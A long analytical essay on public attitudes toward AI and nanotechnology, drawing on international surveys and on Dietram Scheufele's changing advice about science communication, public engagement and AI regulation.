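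These are raw percentages, with no controls for education or other factors. The measure also overlaps with what it is meant to explain, since someone confident that technology benefits society is already close to supporting AI research. The 2004 deference scale had a similar problem.

Independent surveys have found similar patterns, though. Rice and Wu analyzed telephone interviews that the Pew Research Center conducted with 32,330 adults in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020. In 19 of the 20, people who thought science had mostly good effects were more likely to call AI good for society, other things being equal. People who trusted institutions were more likely to do so in 17.

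Flanders and Nungsari's *Conditional Values* (2026) found much the same in newer data from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 24 countries whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The belief that science and technology make the world better was the strongest predictor of a favorable answer overall, and the only one among the leading predictors in every country.

The evidence on news is weaker. In the 2020 Wisconsin survey, 62.5% of people who paid close attention to science and technology news supported the use of AI, compared with 24.8% of those who paid little or none. This looks like the awareness gap for nanotechnology, and an existing interest in technology may again explain it. Close followers of the news were also more likely to expect unintended consequences (76.9% compared with 54.7%), so they had evidently not formed a wholly favorable impression of AI.

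In Rice and Wu's analysis, how often people saw science news was significantly linked to their opinion of AI in only three of the 20 economies, not including the United States. Their model also held trust and opinions of science constant, so if news affects opinion partly by building that trust, as science television seemed to do in 2004, the model understates the influence of news. Even so, these results support the 2005 paper's emphasis on the media less than they support Lee and Scheufele's emphasis on deference.

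### Moral objections and religion

Eom and colleagues asked about moral objections in more detail than the nanotechnology surveys had. They found that 59.4% of Americans expected AI in science and technology to "cross boundaries that should never be crossed", and 64.4% expected that saying what is human would become too difficult. 39.7% thought AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

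Most respondents who felt this unease did not oppose AI outright. Only 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed. At least 32.9% therefore expected AI to cross forbidden boundaries without agreeing that creating it was wrong.

The 26.5% resemble an extreme case of the religious filter, because no benefit would be enough for them. The report has no breakdown by religion, so it is unknown whether they are unusually religious.

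Objections also depend on what kind of AI people have in mind. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults about AI that could feel and perceive from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Of these, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such AI, and 31% disagreed. The question differs too much from the Wisconsin one for an exact comparison, but the result recalls Richard Jones's suspicion that Americans who objected to nanotechnology were thinking of redesigned human beings.

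Rice and Wu found a small link between religion and views of AI. They measured religiosity by combining how often people attended services with how important religion was to them. An increase of one unit on this scale, slightly more than a standard deviation, multiplied the odds of a favorable view of AI by 0.84. That would lower a 65% chance of calling AI good for society to about 61%. Opinions of science explained roughly five times as much of the variation in views of AI as religiosity did.

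The link was significant in 11 of the 20 economies, but not the ones one would expect from the nanotechnology studies. It was stronger in Germany (0.72) than in the United States (0.85), even though the survey of 750 Germans had found traditional religiosity unrelated to attitudes toward nanotechnology. In France, where 72.1% had called nanotechnology morally acceptable, only 43.4% thought AI was good for society, the lowest share of all.

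*Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (2023) directly compares attitudes to the two technologies, using two Dutch samples totaling 614 people. Spirituality predicted skepticism about nanotechnology, AI and human gene editing, while religiosity consistently predicted skepticism only about gene editing. This fits the German finding that a holistic view of people and nature mattered more than churchgoing.

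Flanders and Nungsari sorted 40,960 respondents into 11 groups by their values, without using their views on AI. The least favorable group was religious and socially traditional, with 49.1% calling AI good for humanity, and the most favorable was secular, with 62.2%. But three other religious groups were above 60%, and one of the most secular groups was at 54.1%. Group membership explained only 0.70% of the variation in opinion.

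Their comparison of countries goes against the nanotechnology result. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which they class as religious and traditional, had the highest average, at 65.7%, while a secular group that included the United States, Japan and Sweden averaged 61.0%. These figures leave out people who had not heard of AI or gave no opinion, which matters most in Indonesia and Egypt, where those who answered were a more selected group.

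One of their results looks like the religious filter. In the secular countries, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to view AI favorably. The difference was 8 points in a mixed group of countries, and there was no clear link in the religious and traditional countries. However, optimism about science is not the same as seeing benefits in AI. The filter was also supposed to help explain low support, and support was not low in these religious countries. Neither Flanders and Nungsari nor Rice and Wu tested whether an individual's religiosity weakens the link between seeing benefits in AI and supporting it.

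Both studies also relied on a single good-or-bad question, which could miss a modest effect. In Binder and colleagues' biofuels data, political party was not significantly linked to answers to the single question but was clearly linked to scores on the longer measure (0.15).

### How much depends on the country

The Nature Nanotechnology paper explained differences between countries, but most disagreement about AI is between people in the same country. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analyzed answers from 29 countries to the International Social Survey Programme's questions on job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers, similar to the 6.5% that Shih and colleagues reported for nanotechnology.

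National averages can differ a great deal even when differences between countries make up little of the total variance. About 43% of Finns worried that AI would take over many jobs, compared with about 82% of Filipinos. To see how this is possible, suppose that 50% of people are worried in half of all countries and 70% in the other half, so that the overall figure is 60%. Each country is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance for a yes-or-no answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The share between countries is then 0.01 / 0.24, or about 4%, despite the 20-point gap. Bautista and colleagues used a different statistical model, but the reasoning is similar.

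A country's position also depends on which use of AI the question mentions. Americans were more worried than average about jobs (68% against about 60%) and less comfortable than average with driverless cars, but close to average on robotic surgery. Respondents asked about "AI" in general have to choose their own example, as they did when asked about "nanotechnology".

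## What Scheufele advises for AI and other new technologies

Scheufele's earliest advice was for scientists who wanted public support. If people judge a technology from whatever information is at hand, whoever supplies that information has a lot of influence. He compared the public to people who look for lost keys under a street light because that is where they can see. When UW–Madison announced the 2005 results, he told scientists, "The public is not going to come to you," and advised them to put their work on television and in newspapers, where people already look.

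He also thought scientists had little time. Reporters still treated nanotechnology as science or business news, but he expected them to turn to conflict, "one side versus the other", as the technology developed. If scientists waited, an interest group would choose the frame first. "That makes it important to establish your turf," he said. This advice follows from the cognitive miser account, but any side could use it. An environmental group, for example, could have concluded from the same survey that it should get its warnings out first.

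Starting early may also help less than Scheufele thought, because the framing experiments by Michael Cobb and Kahan's group found effects that were small or depended on people's values.

### Risks, and people who are already informed

In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, published in late 2007, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues compared that year's telephone survey of Americans with a survey of 363 of the country's most cited nanotechnology researchers. The researchers expected more benefits than the public did and worried less about five of the seven risks, including lost jobs and lost privacy. But they worried more about pollution and new health problems, which the press had barely covered. Because people trusted scientists on nanotechnology more than they trusted regulators or the news media, the group urged scientists to lead a public discussion. Scientists might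 have to explain why people should be more concerned about some risks.

The advice is hard to dismiss as public relations, since a scientist who followed it could lose support. But Corley gave a more practical reason for closing the gap. She told Nanowerk (2007), a nanotechnology news site, that the gap "could undermine public support for federal funding" in some areas of research.

The same commentary endorsed another group's call to "educate the public aggressively with facts". Less than three months later, Scheufele presented the religion findings from the same telephone survey and argued nearly the opposite. He said religious opponents were already informed, and the religious filter implies that hearing about more benefits would do little to persuade them. He was vaguer about what to do instead. Devitt reports only that scientists needed to put the technology in context and understand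 public attitudes better.

The two recommendations are compatible if scientists give facts to people who lack them and take a different approach with people who already know them. But a scientist addressing a general audience can't easily tell which people already know the facts.

### The limits of outreach and public meetings

Corley and Scheufele reported in *Outreach Going Wrong?* (2010) that the gap in nanotechnology knowledge between the most and least educated Americans had widened over five years. They blamed traditional outreach, such as museum exhibits and the television science series NOVA, which mostly benefits people who already know a lot. Surveys can't show that outreach caused the widening, but the trend counts against the hope that outreach will inform everyone.

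In his 2011 paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Scheufele argued that public meetings such as Denmark's consensus conferences cannot stand in for public opinion. Organizers of these conferences invite about 2,000 randomly chosen citizens to apply and select 14 to 16 of them, who question experts and agree on a report.

Few people take part in public meetings. In a 2001 poll, 88% of Americans called town hall meetings a good way for officials to learn what the majority thinks, but in a 1995 poll only 8% had spoken at one in the past year. Even a deliberative poll, which starts from a random sample, can lose most of its participants. Of 869 people interviewed for one such poll, 300 came to the discussions, and they were more interested in politics than those who stayed away. The five most talkative members of each discussion group made over half the comments, and the five quietest made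 less than 8%.

Officials can also mistake loud opposition for majority opinion. When the Department of Homeland Security was choosing a site for a laboratory to study dangerous animal and human diseases, it marked some communities down for lack of local acceptance. Residents there also believed that opinion was overwhelmingly negative, but a survey found that support was significantly higher than they thought.

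This is good evidence against using meetings to measure opinion, but weaker evidence against holding them, because sixteen people can raise a problem that experts have missed even if they don't represent the public. Scheufele accepts that meetings can help identify ethical and legal problems early.

He proposed a lasting infrastructure for balanced debate in the media and in conversation. It would expose people to many competing frames, since he thinks no description of a technology is neutral. But his example of success was a National Academy of Engineering campaign to attract more women and minority students to the profession with messages that had tested well. This is effective persuasion, but it is hard to see how it would produce a balanced debate. He also hoped the debates would "help maintain U.S. leadership in science and technology", which not every participant would want.

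### Gene editing

By 2021 Scheufele was writing about CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. In *What we know about effective public engagement on CRISPR and beyond*, Scheufele, Krause and colleagues (2021) complained that people who call for public engagement have a limited understanding of what it is for, which forms work, and how to connect the results to policy.

Co-author Nicole Krause recommended "tailoring communications to people's values" in the university's announcement of the paper (Hamilton 2021, *Human genome editing requires difficult conversations between science and society*). The researchers also favored collaboration, in which scientists and citizens exchange information and work out decisions that fit people's values. The announcement treats both as values-based engagement, but tailoring changes only the message, while collaboration could change what scientists build, or whether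 they build it.

### A seat at the table for AI

Scheufele's argument about AI is mostly about who should decide how it is used. In *Experts alone can't handle AI* (September 2023), Scheufele, Brossard and Newman argued that technical questions about what AI can do are a small part of regulation. They considered it more urgent to settle what AI should be used for, and they think only a broad public debate about values, ethics and fairness can do that.

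Their historical example is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists and policymakers discussed the future of transplanting genes between organisms, with minimal public involvement. They argue that a broader meeting would probably have discussed cost and access too, and that today's CRISPR treatments for sickle cell disease might then have been affordable. They saw the same thing happening with AI. Another small expert meeting in the same town had outlined principles for AI research in 2017, and Senator Chuck Schumer was about to convene forums with technology leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk.

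The sickle cell claim is unconvincing. Discussing cost at the 1975 conference might not have changed any of the decisions about patents, drug prices and health insurance made in the nearly fifty years before those treatments arrived.

They also cite their group's 2022 survey of almost 2,200 researchers who had published on AI. Of these, 90.3% predicted that AI applications would have unintended consequences, and 75.9% did not think society was prepared for AI's potential effects.

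These figures show that experts are uneasy, but they only weakly support giving the public a role. Most widely used technologies have unintended consequences, some of them welcome. In the Wisconsin group's 2025 survey, Eom and colleagues found that 69.5% of Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes from AI and 51.7% expected valuable ones. A researcher who thinks society is unprepared might equally conclude that the government needs more experts.

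A dissertation by a member of the group, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), offers more direct evidence on researchers. Bao found that AI researchers saw about as much risk in AI as the public did, but more benefit. Those who had read social science research on AI were more inclined to give citizens, users and civic groups a say in regulation. This may be because researchers who already favored public involvement were more likely to read such work.

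The public seems to want a say in how society applies science and technology. In the group's 2020 survey, 64.6% of Americans thought it should have one, and only 27.8% thought scientists should be able to do research without consulting the public. Few trusted the institutions that would normally act for them. Only 8.5% mostly or very much trusted Congress to keep society's interests in mind in developing AI, and 9.5% trusted Facebook. Scheufele, Brossard and Newman call for debates in good faith but propose no particular forum, and Scheufele's 2011 paper casts doubt on the obvious options.

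They accept that technology firms can usefully advise regulators, especially if the firms are open about conflicts of interest. Scheufele's own consulting clients include Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the World Health Organization and the World Bank, according to the European Science-Media Hub's profile, *Dietram A. Scheufele*.

A year later, the group reviewed fifteen American surveys from the previous four years to see what the public wanted from regulation (Eom, Newman and colleagues, 2024, *Societal guardrails for AI?*). Opinion was divided, but Americans generally wanted more regulation and government oversight. They welcomed some uses of AI, such as screening for skin cancer, and most wanted problems such as racial bias addressed before AI came into wide use. The paper recommends continuing to monitor public opinion.

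Polls reach people who never attend meetings, which addresses one of Scheufele's complaints from 2011. But *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) points out that polls don't give respondents a chance to hear one another or change their minds, and recommends combining polls with other methods, such as public forums.

### When more evidence fails to persuade

In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (July 2026), Scheufele said that research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret facts in ways that protect existing beliefs, had "thoroughly discredited" the deficit model. More evidence on a contested subject can therefore leave people further apart. He advises framing a message around the audience's values. For instance, American conservatives increasingly talk about "energy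 independence" instead of climate change, and he believes the resulting policies are identical.

The nanotechnology experiments support a milder version of this. In Kahan's study, balanced information moved the opinions of people with different values only slightly apart. Democrats and Republicans saw almost the same risk in AI in 2025, so new evidence had little partisan division to deepen.

Scheufele worries that AI can rephrase a message for each reader in real time. People respond better to messages that seem written for them, which could help in an emergency but becomes "very dark, very quickly" when used for commercial or political purposes. He doesn't expect markets to solve this, or parents to protect their children from products designed to exploit psychological weaknesses. "Meaningful regulatory intervention is the only credible path," he said.

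This technique poses a problem for Scheufele because it automates his own advice. A scientist who presents climate policy as energy independence is also tailoring a message to an audience for a political purpose. Scale and secrecy may make the AI version worse, but he doesn't offer a test for telling acceptable tailoring from manipulation. He seems aware of the problem. In slides for a 2026 talk, *Trusted Science in a Polarized, Uncertain World?*, he asked his audience where the line falls between advocacy and effective science communication, if there is one.

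### From winning support to giving the public a say

Scheufele's aim has shifted somewhat from winning support toward giving the public a say. In 2005 he advised scientists on how to get "your side heard", and in 2023 he wanted the public to help decide what AI should be used for. His view of controversy also seems to have changed. In 2005 he used the fight over "Franken-foods" as an example of what scientists should head off. According to *Public engagement*, an article on academics' experience of engaging the public, the 2021 paper on gene editing lists avoiding controversy as only one of seven possible goals of engagement. *Public engagement* warns that playing down risks to avoid controversy is ethically questionable.

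But the 2007 commentary already called for dialogue, and Scheufele has not given up on persuasion. The 2026 slides recommend ways to get "community buy-in", under a heading that leaves decisions to policymakers and citizens. The change may also partly reflect a different audience, since he was advising scientists in 2005 and writing for general readers in 2023.

### Did early engagement work for nanotechnology?

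Brigitte Nerlich, who had studied how nanotechnology was pictured, wrote in 2018 on the blog Making Science Public (*Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*) that the technology never provoked the outcry academics had expected, "despite of (or because of)" the early engagement.

Her parenthesis matters because the same history would have followed whether engagement prevented a backlash or there was never going to be one. Scheufele's own evidence makes it unlikely that public meetings calmed the population at large, since they could hardly have reassured people who never heard about them. Few people attend such meetings, and from 1992 to 2009 American newspapers of every size covered science-related meetings fewer than 20 times a year on average.

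Simons, Zimmer and colleagues (2009), in *The slings and arrows of communication on nanotechnology*, offer a simpler explanation for the public's calm. People felt hopeful about nanotechnology and had no vivid, frightening images of what could go wrong. Simons and colleagues warned that attitudes might change suddenly if the news linked nanotechnology to actual harm. If they were right, the public stayed calm more because of luck than because of good communication.

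Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley give engagement much more credit in a 2023 article for The Conversation. They write that nanotechnology faced organized opposition, including protests and a bombing campaign against researchers. They argue that it thrived because scientists and officials worked with a wide range of outsiders, including activists and scholars from other fields, on safety research, technical standards and international agreements. They found AI policy "much more exclusionary", with the White House consulting chief executives and the Senate favoring technical experts.

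Maynard co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knows this history well but is also judging his own work. Their account is more plausible than the idea that engagement reassured the public, because a few dozen well-chosen people can improve a safety standard even if nobody else hears about it. It supports bringing outsiders into AI policy early, but it doesn't show that involving the wider public would prevent a backlash.

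It may already be too late for scientists to supply the first frame that people encounter for AI. Nerlich saw high awareness of AI in 2018, with opinion polarized between enthusiasts and alarmists and the phrase "Franken-algorithm" already in use.

John (2026), in *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening*, questions whether public deliberation should start with new technologies, where facts and values are so entangled that deliberating well is very hard. He suggests deliberating more on mundane matters, such as cancer screening, and using the results in more controversial cases. For AI, this might mean starting with a narrow medical use before asking citizens what AI in general should be for.

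### Survey findings and democratic principles

Some of Scheufele's advice follows from survey findings and some from a view of democracy. *Public attitudes to genetic technology for invasive pest control* (2025) distinguishes three reasons for engaging the public: to achieve the organizers' goals, such as acceptance; to make better decisions; and to follow a fair democratic procedure.

Advice to reach the mass media early, or to frame facts around people's values, serves the organizers' goals. Surveys and experiments can test whether it works, and the results so far suggest modest effects. The Asilomar argument is about making better decisions, which can also be tested, but there is little evidence so far. *A decade of public engagement regarding human germline gene editing*, a review of 31 engagement studies, concludes that researchers still need to spell out how such engagement might affect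 society.

The case for giving the public a say in decisions about AI is mainly democratic, and polls can't settle it. People who will live with AI would have a claim to be consulted about it even if only 30% of Americans had wanted a say in how society uses technology. In fact, 64.6% wanted one, but that doesn't show that their involvement would lead to better rules.

Public opinion doesn't entirely support Scheufele's idea of what the debate should be about, either. Eom and colleagues asked Americans in 2025 how to divide future debate on AI policy, and respondents gave 57% of it to science and 42% to the public's values.
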